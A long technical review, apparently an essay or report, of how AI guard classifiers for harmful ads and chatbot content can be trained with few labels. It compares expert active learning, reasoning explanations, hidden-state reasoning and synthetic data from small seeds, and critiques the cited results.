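Krause and Chang trained two versions of Google's Gemini Nano, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters, on two tasks. They called one task more complex because the experts agreed less on it. For the baseline, each model trained on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels, of which around 95% were benign. For the comparison, each trained on the ads that the loop had selected and the experts had labelled, about 40% of them positive. The loop ran for six rounds on the simpler task and five on the more complex one. All scores are kappas:

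| | Simpler task | More complex task |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd labels with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Nano-1 (1.8 billion), crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Nano-1, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Nano-2 (3.25 billion), crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Nano-2, expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |

Nano-2's relative gains are 56% and 65%. Nano-1 gained almost nothing, although it matched the baseline with a tiny fraction of the labels.

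These kappas are easier to understand as percentage agreement. If the experts and the model each mark 40% of ads as positive, a kappa of 0.56 means they agree on 79% of ads, and 0.38 means 70%. At a kappa of 0.13, Nano-1 would agree with the experts on about 58%, slightly less than the 60% for a model that labelled every ad benign, so both versions of Nano-1 were close to useless on the more complex task.

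Even the best models agreed with the experts slightly less than crowdworkers did (0.56 versus 0.59, and 0.38 versus 0.41). An operator could use such a model to replace crowdworkers, but not the experts.

The evaluation sets were also small, with about 250 ads for the simpler task and 150 for the more complex one. With 150 ads and the same 40% share, the 95% margin around a kappa of 0.38 is roughly ±0.15, as large as the reported gain. Krause and Chang give no error margins and don't mention repeating the training with different seeds. The gain on the simpler task is better supported because it is larger and was measured on more ads.

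### Where the figure of 10,000 comes from

Going from 100,000 crowd labels to 450 or 250 expert labels is a reduction of about 220 or 400 times. (Krause and Chang put the larger training set at about 400 labels in one place and 450 in another.) They also report that production systems with larger models have used up to four orders of magnitude less data with the same or better quality, but they don't name the models or give label counts or scores. A 10,000-fold reduction from 100,000 would leave ten labels, fewer than in any experiment they describe. If those systems also ended up with about 250 labels, the same reduction would mean they started with 2.5 million.

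The label budget is larger than the training set. Including the evaluation ads, the experts labelled about 650 ads for the simpler task and 400 for the more complex one. The evaluation ads count toward the label budget because the team used agreement on them to decide when to stop the loop. Pairs of experts rated the training ads, and if pairs also rated the evaluation ads, the experts made about 1,300 and 800 individual judgments.

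The reduction is also smaller when we count only harmful examples. About 5% of the crowd labels, or 5,000 ads, were positive. The two expert-labelled training sets had about 160 and 100 positive ads, so the number of harmful examples fell about 30-fold and 50-fold.

### Better labels or better examples?

The comparison changed the label quality, the choice of examples and the class balance (from 5% to 40% positive) all at once, so it can't show which change helped Nano-2. A model trained mostly on benign ads tends to flag too few harmful ones, and choosing a new threshold might have recovered some of the lost performance.

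The test also favoured the expert-trained models. The team tested the crowd-trained models on expert-labelled ads from the loop, so every test ad was the kind of borderline case the expert-trained models were trained on. Lin and colleagues' experiment on ToxicChat showed how much a classifier can gain from training data that resembles the test. Ordinary ads rarely look like these pairs, so the scores are of little use for estimating how many false alarms either version would raise in live traffic.

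Some evidence suggests that label quality was only part of the problem. On the simpler task, the crowd labels agreed with the experts at 0.59, but Nano-2 reached only 0.36 after training on 100,000 crowd labels. Errors in those labels don't obviously explain such a large gap.

Separating the causes would take two more training runs, one on expert labels for randomly chosen ads and one on crowd labels for the ads the loop selected. The data for the second run probably exists, because Krause and Chang compared crowd and expert labels on the full selected set, but they don't report training a model on those crowd labels.

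In their experience, expert labels reliably beat crowdsourced data only when the experts agree with each other at a kappa above 0.8. Their own more complex task is a partial exception, since Nano-2 improved on it even though the experts' kappa was 0.78.

Crowd labels can come much closer to an expert's than they did on these ads. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had crowdworkers label German TikTok comments for hostility towards immigrants, with three or six people reading each test comment. An independent expert then labelled 120 of the comments. The expert agreed with the majority vote at a kappa of 0.73 and with individual crowdworkers at 0.65 on average, because the vote removed some of the individual errors. The crowdworkers agreed with each other at only 0.47.

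The wording of the question also mattered. In a pilot with one overall question, agreement beyond chance was 0.18. The team then asked separately whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed them negatively. Agreement rose to between 0.43 and 0.49, though on a slightly different measure. For a few hundred carefully chosen ads, collecting several crowd labels per ad with a better question might provide part of what the experts did for less money.

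### Finding 250 harmful examples

The clear benefit of selection is that people read far fewer harmless items. If 5% of ads are harmful, a random sample needs 250/0.05 = 5,000 ads to include about 250 harmful ones. At 1%, it needs 25,000. Krause and Chang say clickbait makes up less than 1% of production traffic, so even their crowd-labelled set, which was 5% clickbait, probably had a higher share than a random sample would.

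At the loop's rate of 40%, 625 ads are enough, one-eighth of the random sample needed at 5% prevalence. Other systems have made similar gains. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) found that, in a year of daily use on a content platform, sampling guided by a classifier's scores raised the share of violating items by a factor of 6 to 11 with the same number of labels. Markov and colleagues report up to 22 times as many undesired samples for rare kinds of harm.

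A factor of eight is still far smaller than 220 or 400. Better labels and more informative examples may account for some of the rest. The crowd-trained models may also never have needed 100,000 labels. Krause and Chang report no learning curve, or even a baseline trained on 5,000 crowd labels, so readers can't tell how many of the 100,000 were redundant.

An older experiment shows how large that effect can be. In *Is More Data Better?*, Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022) trained a small classifier to detect personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, using pools of 20,000 comments of which 5% or 10% were abusive. With active learning, the classifier needed only 170 to 220 labels to reach 90% of the F1 it got from all 20,000, roughly a hundredfold reduction. Random sampling needed only 100 to 150 more labels. Because 90% of full performance is a lenient target, the number of labels could be cut at least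 50-fold without any selection method.

### Active learning against random sampling

Controlled tests start every method from the same labelled examples, give each the same budget and change only how it chooses the next items to label. Recent tests of this kind on hate speech give little support to the idea that borderline examples are always the best to label.

Hakimi and colleagues compared four selection methods against random sampling, using 530 labels and ten random seeds. None of the four was reliably better than random sampling. The most consistent method picked the comments whose labels the classifier was least sure of. With human labels, it raised the average F1 across both classes by 0.2 to 2.6 points, depending on the classifier. With labels from GPT-5.2, its effect ranged from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 1.9.

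However, a language model had already filtered the pool for comments about immigration, and about 22% of the test comments were hostile. Random sampling finds plenty of harmful examples in such a pool, so a selection method helps less. The count of 530 labels also excludes about 180 that the team used to decide when to stop training.

For a team with a small budget, the label prices in this study may matter more than the selection method. A human label cost about 8 cents and a GPT-5.2 label about a tenth of a cent. Three of the four classifiers did better with 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels ($28) than with 3,800 human labels ($316).

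In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) tested the harder case, in which only about 1% of documents belong to the target class. They used a small language model, DistilRoBERTa, and compared eight methods of selecting documents to label against random sampling. Each run started with 100 labelled documents, half of them positive, and added 1,000 more in ten rounds. They repeated every experiment 25 times.

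One task was to find news articles on world affairs, and the other was to find hate speech against religious groups. In some hate-speech runs, all 50 positive examples at the start were attacks on Muslims, which imitates a keyword search that finds only one kind of harm. The last column below gives the share of hate speech against other religions that the classifier caught in these runs. The two F1 columns come from runs that started with representative examples.

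| Selection method | News, F1 | Hate speech, F1 | Hate speech against other religions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.52 | 0.13 | 17% |
| Least confident prediction | 0.69 | 0.05 | 2% |
| Similar to labelled items, different prediction | 0.68 | 0.07 | 14% |
| Least like the labelled set | 0.58 | 0.19 | 55% |

On news, choosing the examples the classifier was least confident about clearly beat random sampling. On hate speech, it did worse than random sampling, even with a representative starting sample. The hate-speech classifier was poor in every round, with an average precision of 0.12 or less, so its decision boundary was a bad guide to which comments were borderline. With the narrow starting sample, it also misclassified attacks on other religions with high confidence, so the method rarely chose those comments.

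Contrastive active learning, in the third row, is probably the closest of the eight methods to Google's loop. It selects documents that resemble labelled ones but get a different prediction. It did well on news and badly on hate speech. Google's loop could avoid this problem because it starts with a language model that has been given the policy, and it spreads its choices over many clusters. But the hate-speech result is a reason to want a random-sampling baseline for the ad experiments.

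The method that did best on hate speech trains another small classifier to tell labelled documents from unlabelled ones, then selects the documents that look least like the labelled ones. It doesn't use the original classifier's predictions. After the narrow start, it found 101 positive comments, and 94 of them were about religions missing from the first 100 documents.

Finding more positives did not always produce a better classifier. From the same narrow start, the least-confident method found 69 positive comments and ended with an F1 of 0.06. Random sampling ended with an F1 of 0.13, although a random sample of 1,000 comments would contain only about 13 positives. The fixed threshold may explain part of this difference, because the classifier trained with the least-confident method flagged very little.

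None of these classifiers would be usable as a guard, because precision on hate speech stayed below 0.2 for every method. The budget of 1,100 labels also excludes the labels needed to find the first 50 positive comments, which would take about 3,700 by random sampling at this prevalence. Silcock and Löwe also used the test sets to choose the number of training passes, but they tuned it only for random sampling, so this shouldn't favour the other methods.

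Studies in this field often use labels that they don't count. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review of similar methods in ecology, found that studies almost never include validation labels in their reported budgets. It also recommends repeating the random baseline, because the baseline's reported performance can differ by as much as 13% between studies that use the same data and settings.

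A practical safeguard is to also label some randomly chosen texts, as Markov and colleagues did at OpenAI. Random sampling costs more per harmful example, but it gives every kind of harm some chance of reaching an annotator, including kinds the classifier scores as safe.

### Growing a seed of offensive ads

In *Enhancing User Safety*, another Google team (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) started from known offensive ads and searched for their neighbours. They wanted to catch ads that are offensive only when shown for a particular search, such as an ad for a "Night Out Dress" shown to someone looking for a dress for an eight-year-old's graduation.

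The team linked ads in a graph, with stronger links between ads whose images and landing pages were more alike. People had already labelled a seed set of offensive ads. An algorithm called label propagation spread the "offensive" label along the links, so ads with strong links to offensive ads got high scores. Ads that scored above a threshold joined the seed set. The team used this larger set to pick out borderline pairs of searches and ads, both from live traffic and from ads that existing filters had rejected.

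Human raters labelled these pairs first. A large Gemini model, the teacher, was trained on several thousand of the labelled pairs and then labelled millions more from the graph. A small, fast student model was trained only on the teacher's labels. In a live trial, the student cut the number of offensive pairs shown by more than 80% compared with the previous model, at the same false positive rate. On a human-labelled test set, the student's area under the precision-recall curve was more than double the previous model's.

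This is strong evidence for the whole system, but not that a small seed is enough. Kumar and colleagues don't give the size of the seed, and they used thousands more human labels for the teacher. The old model had a simpler design and had learned only from human labels, and the team doesn't report results for the new system without the graph, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from searching the graph, the teacher's labels or the student's design.

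A separate, larger Gemini model, rather than people, judged the results of the live trial. The team gave this judge a different architecture from the teacher's so the two would be less likely to make the same mistakes. When the judge and human specialists disagreed on difficult examples, a panel of policy experts agreed with the judge more often than with the specialists. Because those examples were chosen for their difficulty, the panel's verdicts don't show how accurate the judge was on the trial's ordinary traffic.

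## Guard models trained to reason from 500 to 5,000 examples

Krause and Chang tried to get more from each label by choosing which ads the experts should read. Another way is to attach an explanation to each label. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien of NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter guard to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. With 5,000 examples, it scored as well as with the full training set of about 87,000. They conclude that reasoning guards need far fewer examples than guards that learn only labels, but they never trained a label-only guard on the smaller sets. A later controlled test on a 1-billion-parameter model found that reasoning made no difference to accuracy on standard benchmarks. The case for reasoning is somewhat stronger when the guard has to apply a policy it didn't see in training.

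### Writing explanations for existing labels

The team started with two labelled datasets, WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0. For each example, they gave DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, the list of harm categories, the user's request, the assistant's reply and the correct labels. They asked it to explain why those labels applied without mentioning that it had been given them. The explanations averaged 15 sentences, or about 300 tokens.

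The researchers read 100 explanations and found that many repeated themselves, ran on too long or mentioned the labels. A guard trained on explanations that mention the labels would refer to labels it doesn't have in use. The researchers filtered the explanations with text patterns, a repetition check and a language model judge, then regenerated the ones that failed.

Showing the teacher the label keeps each explanation consistent with it, but the teacher will then also generate explanations that support wrong labels, which is a risk with WildGuardMix's GPT-4 labels. Sreedhar and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not thoroughly check whether the explanations were correct. *ConsisGuard* (2026) uses the same method but discards explanations that fail to justify the final decision, which might also remove some mislabelled examples.

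Llama 3.1 8B Instruct then learned to produce the explanation r, followed by the verdict y, for each input x. The loss for one example is

L = −Σ log P(r_t | x, r_1, …, r_(t−1)) − log P(y | x, r),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the explanation. The verdict takes up only a few tokens, so most of the loss comes from imitating the teacher's text. At test time the guard writes its own explanation and then its verdict. For WildGuardMix the verdict has three parts: whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. A set of 500 examples can therefore contain up to 1,500 labels.

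### The learning curve

At each of four sizes, the team drew four random subsets of WildGuardMix and trained a separate model on each. They tested the models on nine benchmarks, five with requests and four with replies. The table gives the mean F1 and the standard deviation across subsets:

| Training examples | Requests | Replies | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.798 | 0.743 | 0.774 |
| 500 | 0.726 ± 0.029 | 0.773 ± 0.009 | 0.746 ± 0.016 |
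| 1,000 | 0.779 ± 0.006 | 0.780 ± 0.009 | 0.780 ± 0.003 |
| 2,500 | 0.840 ± 0.004 | 0.812 ± 0.006 | 0.828 ± 0.004 |
| 5,000 | 0.844 ± 0.002 | 0.827 ± 0.007 | 0.840 ± 0.005 |
| Full set | 0.846 | 0.836 | 0.841 |

The guard did worse than the untrained model when trained on 500 examples, and barely better when trained on 1,000. Most of the improvement came between 1,000 and 2,500 examples, with almost none after 5,000.

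The paper's main results, however, give 0.828 for 500 examples and 0.842 for 5,000. At 500 examples, the main result and the learning-curve score are five standard deviations apart, so an unusually good subset can't explain the difference, but training time probably does. The models on the learning curve made five passes through their examples. In a separate experiment, the team trained on one fixed set of 500 for 50 passes and refers to the main results for the score, so the 0.828 most likely comes from that run.

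If so, the learning curve mostly reflects how long the models trained. Fifty passes through 500 examples and five passes through 5,000 both take about 780 updates at the team's batch size of 32, but the 500-example models on the curve had only 78. With the number of updates held equal, ten times as many examples raised F1 from 0.828 to about 0.84, compared with a rise of 0.09 on the curve. Too few updates may also have lowered the scores of T5 XXL's soft prompts and the early points on Alderete and colleagues' curve. A team with 500 examples should probably make many more than five passes, although the evidence for 50 comes from a single subset.

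The untrained Llama model already scored 0.774, most of the final score. The 50-pass run added 0.054 to that, and the full set added 0.067.

The averages also obscure some losses on test data that resembles the training data. On WildGuardTest's replies, F1 was 0.785 with the full set, 0.777 with 5,000 examples and 0.716 with 500. The 500-example model lost little or nothing on two less familiar sources, scoring 0.732 on ToxicChat and 0.786 on OpenAI Moderation, compared with 0.725 and 0.793 for the full set. The gap was larger for the models trained on Aegis 2.0. With 5,000 examples, their average fell only from 0.846 to 0.841, but F1 on Aegis replies fell from 0.844 to 0.740. An operator whose traffic resembles the training data could therefore still gain from more labels. The results are all F1 scores, so they don't show how many harmless requests each guard would flag.

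### Did the explanations save labels?

The label-only version of the guard, trained on the full set, scored 0.832. The reasoning guard beat it with 5,000 examples, about one-seventeenth as many, and gained nothing from the other 82,000. If label-only training also levels off early, 5,000 labels without explanations would have reached about 0.832 too. Explanations would then have improved accuracy slightly without reducing the number of labels needed. Testing this would require training label-only guards on the same subsets for the same number of updates.

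The improvement from 0.832 to 0.841 came from two of the nine benchmarks. F1 rose from 0.724 to 0.793 on OpenAI Moderation and from 0.879 to 0.938 on the replies to XSTest prompts. On the other seven, the reasoning guard scored 0.007 lower on average than the label-only guard. The standard deviations reported for the full-set models cover repeated outputs from one trained model, so they don't show how much results would differ with a second training run.

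Another experiment suggests that the guard doesn't need to write out its reasoning in use. The team trained a dual-mode model on explanations for half the examples and verdicts alone for the rest, with a marker at the start of each prompt to set the mode. The model scored 0.846 with reasoning and 0.847 without. Both scores were higher than the label-only guard's, so the explanations seem to have helped during training, much as Alderete and colleagues' decoder benefited from reasons placed after the verdict.

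Short explanations worked as well as long ones on the standard benchmarks. When DeepSeek-R1 condensed each explanation to one sentence of about 15 tokens, the average score stayed at 0.841. Full-length reasoning increased the time per item by 171% from a baseline of 0.019 seconds, while one-sentence reasoning increased it by 35%.

Even if explanations reduce the number of labels needed, the label count leaves out much of what the guard learned from. At 300 tokens each, 5,000 explanations add 1.5 million tokens of text from a model with 84 times as many parameters as the guard. This can be a good trade for a team that finds computing much cheaper than people's time.

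### Policies that were not in the training data

Sreedhar and colleagues also tested the guards on two collections of custom policies, and included each policy in the guard's input. DynaGuardrail covers general safety, attempts to override a chatbot's instructions, and bans on financial and tax advice. CoSApien describes settings with their own rules, such as a game in which players may use slurs. Some of these rules contradict the policies in the training data.

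| | Nine safety benchmarks | DynaGuardrail | CoSApien | Custom-policy average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.774 | 0.746 | 0.822 | 0.788 |
| Labels only, full set | 0.832 | 0.871 | 0.818 | 0.845 |
| Reasoning, 500 examples | 0.828 | 0.870 | 0.860 | 0.864 |
| Reasoning, 5,000 examples | 0.842 | 0.879 | 0.862 | 0.871 |
| Reasoning, full set | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.878 |
| One-sentence reasoning | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.837 | 0.854 |
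| Dual mode, reasoning off | 0.847 | 0.877 | 0.832 | 0.855 |
| Dual mode, reasoning on | 0.846 | 0.870 | 0.865 | 0.868 |

Reasoning made almost no difference on DynaGuardrail. On CoSApien, training on 87,000 labels barely changed the score, while training on 500 examples with explanations raised it by 0.04. This is the best evidence in the study that explanations can produce gains that more labels can't, but it is modest because repeated outputs from the same model had a standard deviation of about 0.02. The guard also did better on CoSApien when it wrote its reasoning at length.

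Training on a related task helped further. The team added 1,080 conversations in which a chatbot has to stay within the topics its operator allows, again with explanations from DeepSeek-R1, and the CoSApien score rose from 0.862 to 0.909.

Repeating the main experiments with a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, again on the full training set, gave the opposite result. Reasoning raised the average on the safety benchmarks from 0.807 to 0.830, but it raised the custom-policy average only from 0.831 to 0.834 and lowered the score on DynaGuardrail.

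*AdaGuard* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two 4-billion-parameter models to choose when to reason about changing policies. The reward discouraged reasoning on examples that were easy for the teacher. After training, one model used reasoning for about 50% of policies and the other for about 43%, and reasoning improved their verdicts on net. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* similarly recommends that users of its 4-billion-parameter guard leave reasoning off for standard safety categories and turn it on for complex or novel policies.

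### Finding difficult examples

A guard that samples its explanations can give different verdicts on the same text, and Sreedhar and colleagues used this to find difficult training examples. They ran a trained guard four times on every prompt in WildGuardMix. The guard was right all four times on 85% of the prompts. They treated prompts with two or three correct verdicts as difficult, because these probably lie near the guard's decision boundary. A prompt the guard nearly always gets wrong is more likely to be mislabelled.

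The team added extra copies of the difficult examples to the training set and trained the guard again, which raised the average from 0.841 to 0.848. Some of that gain could come from the extra training, because the study didn't test repeating randomly chosen examples instead. Reinforcement learning on the difficult examples, starting from a guard trained on 5,000, lowered the average by 1.1%.

Unlike active learning, this kind of mining can't reduce labelling, because checking whether the guard was right requires a label for every text.

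Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, had already used difficult examples in a different way. For each one, they paired an output o⁺ that reached the right verdict with an output o⁻ that reached the wrong one. They then minimised

−α log σ(β log[P(o⁺)/P_ref(o⁺)] − β log[P(o⁻)/P_ref(o⁻)]),

where P_ref is the model before this stage, σ is the sigmoid function and β is a constant. The loss falls when the model makes the correct output more likely relative to the incorrect one. The weight α is between 0.8 and 1.2, and is higher for examples that the model got wrong more often. This stage used 14,000 to 23,000 pairs and raised average F1 by 0.7 to 1.0 points.

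### GuardReasoner and the label-only control

GuardReasoner's training set is far larger than 5,000. Liu and colleagues combined 127,544 examples from WildGuardMix, the first Aegis dataset, BeaverTails and ToxicChat. GPT-4o saw the correct labels and wrote the explanations. The team trained Llama models of three sizes and tested them on 13 benchmarks for harmful requests, harmful replies and refusals. Average F1 was as follows:

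| | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 74.7 | 72.7 | 67.5 |
| Explanations and labels | 81.0 | 81.9 | 83.3 |
| With difficult examples added | 82.0 | 82.6 | 84.0 |

Explanations seem to add 6 to 16 points, but the label-only scores are suspiciously low. They fall as the model gets larger, and the 8B version scored only 56.6 on detecting refusals, while the same model trained on WildGuardMix labels alone scored 87.7. The low scores seem to reflect a problem with the baseline more than a limit on what a model can learn from labels.

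Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, repeated the comparison more carefully on almost the same examples. Na trained Llama 3.2 1B once with explanations and once with only the verdicts, keeping the data, optimiser and training schedule the same. Over three seeds, average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. Both versions made one pass through the data. The released GuardReasoner model of this size, which made three passes and had the extra stage for difficult examples, scored 82.05 on Na's tests. That is less than one point above Na's verdict-only version, whereas explanations had seemed to add 6 or 7 points at this size.

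A 395-million-parameter encoder trained only on labels reached 82.90, so a model can score well on these benchmarks without being trained to reason. Its lead over the Llama models is little evidence about the effect of reasoning, because it also has a different architecture and newer pretraining.

Na also tested whether the written reasoning affects the verdict. When the guard wrote several new explanations for the same input, the majority verdict differed from the original on only 5% of inputs. A probe on the guard's hidden states gave an average confidence in "harmful" of about 0.67 both early in the explanation and at the verdict. Na concludes that the verdict is usually fixed before the guard starts writing. The resampling test supports this fairly well, but the probe result is weaker evidence because confidence could rise on some inputs and fall on others without changing the average.

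Reasoning may also cause guards to miss more harmful items at strict thresholds. At a false positive rate of 1%, Na's encoder caught 44.8% of harmful items, compared with 10.1% for the reasoning guard. Some of this gap may come from the architecture, because Na compared an encoder with a decoder. After generating reasoning that supports a verdict, a guard tends to give that verdict a probability close to 1, so its scores rank uncertain cases poorly. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) similarly found that reasoning improves overall accuracy but can reduce recall at strict thresholds.

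Neither GuardReasoner nor Na's study reports results for 500 to 5,000 training examples. Na's encoder reached 81.43 with a quarter of the training data, which is still about 32,000 examples. GuardReasoner gives scores for four training sizes between 100,358 and 127,544, but these don't form an ordinary learning curve, because the sizes of the three smaller sets match the full set with one source removed each time. Removing BeaverTails (27,186 examples) lowered the 8B model's F1 on requests by 2.5 points, and removing ToxicChat (2,801 examples) lowered it by 0.2.

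Explanations may also help a team with a small dataset find wrong labels. Liu and colleagues asked three annotators to reconsider cases in which GuardReasoner had disagreed with the benchmark labels, using its predictions and explanations. After these corrections, the 8B model's F1 on requests rose from 81.1 to 89.9, while Llama Guard 3's rose by less than a point. The new scores are biased towards GuardReasoner because the annotators started from its apparent errors and read its explanations. Even so, they suggest that a fair number of the original labels were disputable.

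### Reasoning without writing it out

Several groups have tried to keep the benefits of explanations without the time it takes to write them. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) describe LR-Guard, which reasons in hidden states. It learns from their earlier guard, ARBITER, which writes the best case that a prompt is harmless, the best case that it is harmful, and then a comparison of the two.

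LR-Guard replaces this text with 32 trainable tokens after the prompt: 8 for the harmless reading, 8 for the harmful one and 16 for the comparison. A frozen Llama 3.1 8B with a LoRA adapter processes them all in a single pass. For each of the three stages, training compares a summary h of the teacher's hidden states with a summary z of the hidden states at LR-Guard's tokens, and minimises

Σ [1 − cos(h_i, z_i)].

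This aligns the two summaries. Other loss terms train the guard to match the correct labels and the teacher's probabilities, and train a second adapter to reconstruct the written reasoning on request.

LR-Guard cut the time needed to give a verdict and list the unsafe phrases in a single prompt from 9.8 seconds to 0.5. Islam and colleagues trained and tested a separate version on each of three datasets. The F1 scores were 88.0 on Aegis 2.0 (87.2 for the teacher), 88.9 on WildGuardMix (89.1) and 83.7 on ToxicChat (82.3). The team didn't compare LR-Guard with the same model trained only on labels, so it is unclear how much the hidden reasoning contributes. Training also used annotations of the phrases that make each prompt unsafe, so a count of labelled prompts doesn't cover all the annotation.

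The version of LR-Guard trained on ToxicChat is closest to the 5,000-example setting, because the dataset's training half has about 5,080 prompts. On ToxicChat, the teacher scored 82.3 with its written reasoning. An older T5-large classifier of about 770 million parameters, also trained on ToxicChat but without reasoning, scored 82.2. The two differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of reasoning, but it gave no obvious advantage on familiar data. On unfamiliar prompts, the ToxicChat version missed 37% of the harmful ones in WildGuardTest and 28% in Aegis 2.0. The version trained on WildGuardMix had the opposite problem on Aegis 2.0, flagging 40% of the harmless prompts.

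The reconstructed explanations are only partly reliable. An annotator compared 100 of them with the teacher's originals and judged that 72 preserved all three stages. In 15 cases, the reconstructed conclusion disagreed with the guard's actual verdict.

*RealGuard* (2026) tested another form of hidden reasoning on GuardReasoner models. The method beat continued training on written explanations by 0.65 points at 1 billion parameters, 1.63 at 3 billion and 1.41 at 8 billion. It also beat a label-only control. So the evidence on explanations isn't all negative, but these models had already been trained on more than 127,000 examples.

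### Models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters

Developers of recent small guards have added explanations without testing whether they reduce the need for labels. NVIDIA's 4-billion-parameter guard, released in November 2025, is built on Gemma 3. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B*, it was trained on one-sentence explanations by Qwen3-32B, a much smaller teacher than DeepSeek-R1. YuFeng-XGuard, a 2026 guard with 0.6 billion parameters, also explains its verdicts. *TRACE* (2026) lists 2.8 million training examples for YuFeng-XGuard, more than twice the 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard, a same-sized guard that gives no explanations.

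*ProGuard* (2025), which covers images as well as text, is one of the few studies to use a small number of explanations. It compares a guard trained on 2,000 explanations by GPT-4o before reinforcement learning on the main dataset with one trained by reinforcement learning alone. Neither was clearly better across five tasks, and the guard trained on explanations wrote about twice as much (an average of 114 tokens, compared with 52).

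As of October 2026, no published study appears to have trained guards of this size with and without explanations on the same 500 to 5,000 examples. Small models might gain more from explanations because they start with less knowledge, but they might also imitate the teacher's reasoning poorly. When Na trained a 220-million-parameter T5 model to reason before giving a verdict, its F1 was 73.0, compared with 80.0 when trained on verdicts alone.

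## Training on synthetic examples grown from a small seed

Teacher-written explanations still need texts to explain, and a language model can write those texts too. The developer gives it a small seed, such as a written policy, a few example texts or an existing dataset. It then generates thousands of new texts from the seed, and the same model or another one labels them.

On narrow policies, small guardrail models trained on synthetic examples have scored close to the much larger models that generated the examples. Training them takes few human labels, sometimes none, because the larger model's judgment replaces them. The small model can therefore learn the larger model's mistakes. Generating more examples also often stops helping long before it becomes expensive.

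### From a seed to a training set

When developers repeatedly ask a language model to write harmful requests, it tends to produce the same few, so they usually give it a list of topics, situations or writing styles to work through. They can also ask it for variants of a newly seen attack.

Each text then needs a label. The developer can choose the label first and ask the model for a text to match it, such as a request that breaks a certain rule, but the model may write something that doesn't fit. Alternatively, the model writes the text first and a teacher, often a large guard, labels it, but the teacher may mislabel it. With either method, the developer then removes duplicates and texts with suspicious labels, and trains the small guard on the rest.

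### BARRED: a policy and 10 to 30 unlabelled examples

*BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) starts from a task description and 10 to 30 unlabelled examples, one of the smallest seeds in this literature. Mazza and Levi, who both work at the company Plurai, used GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for every step of generation and checking.

The model first lists dimensions, which are the ways cases can differ that matter for the rule. For a ban on revealing employees' locations, one dimension might be whose location the coordinates describe. The model then lists possible values for each dimension, with a probability for each, which encourages it to include unusual ones. For each new example, the program picks a dimension, a value and a label at random. GPT-5-mini then writes a borderline case to match and explains the label.

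Copies of the model then debate whether the label is correct. One copy, the advocate, always defends the intended label. Two others act as judges, one told to favour recall and the other to favour precision. The program keeps the example if both judges agree with the intended label after the first or second round. Otherwise the generator gets the judges' objections and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

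In one draft meant to comply with the location rule, a customer service agent gave the coordinates of three named technicians. Both judges rejected the draft, and the revised version gave only the coordinates of service centres.

Such a check works less well when the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose 30% of drafts have the wrong label, and each judge accepts 20% of those and 80% of the rest. If the judges' errors are independent, 0.3 × 0.2² = 1.2% of all drafts pass with the wrong label and 0.7 × 0.8² = 44.8% pass with the right one, so 2.6% of the kept examples have the wrong label. If the two judges always agree, those shares are 6% and 56%, and 9.7% of the kept examples have the wrong label. Mazza and Levi's judges are the same model with different instructions, so their errors probably overlap.

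### BARRED's four tasks

The team generated 1,000 training examples for each of four tasks:

- **Repetition:** whether a customer service agent follows a rule to send a set message when a user repeats or rephrases the same message three times.
- **Privacy:** whether the agent reveals the GPS coordinates of individual employees.
- **Plans:** whether an AI agent's research plan follows its instructions, for example by using only the tools listed.
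- **Health:** whether a text contains health advice.

None of these tasks is a general test for harmful requests. The table gives accuracy on test examples with human labels:

| | Repetition | Privacy | Plans | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test examples | 158 | 112 | 164 | 200 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, trained | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, trained | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, trained | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
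| Qwen2.5 14B, untrained | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, untrained | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5-mini, source of the data | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| OSS-Safeguard 20B | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Glider 3.8B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The gains over the untrained models are large. On three of the tasks, the untrained 14-billion-parameter model was close to random guessing, and training it on 1,000 synthetic examples raised its accuracy by 32 to 45 points.

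The paper's small models outperform GPT-4.1-nano, apart from a tie on privacy, but the 3-billion-parameter guard trails GPT-5-mini on three of the four tasks and GPT-4.1 on two. The paper's claim that its small models consistently outperform leading proprietary models is therefore too broad. The 3B guard matches OSS-Safeguard, OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter guard for custom policies, or beats it by at most 4 points. The test sets are small, so the 95% margin around each of the 3B guard's scores is 4 to 7 points.

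On health advice, all three trained models beat GPT-5-mini, which produced their training data. This is possible because GPT-5-mini wrote each text to fit a label, and the debate removed many of the texts that didn't fit, so GPT-5-mini never had to classify the texts in a single attempt.

### What the debate adds

Mazza and Levi also trained on generated examples that they had not checked, and on examples that a single model had criticised and revised by itself:

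| | Human-labelled test | Synthetic test |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| No check | 0.58 | 0.65 |
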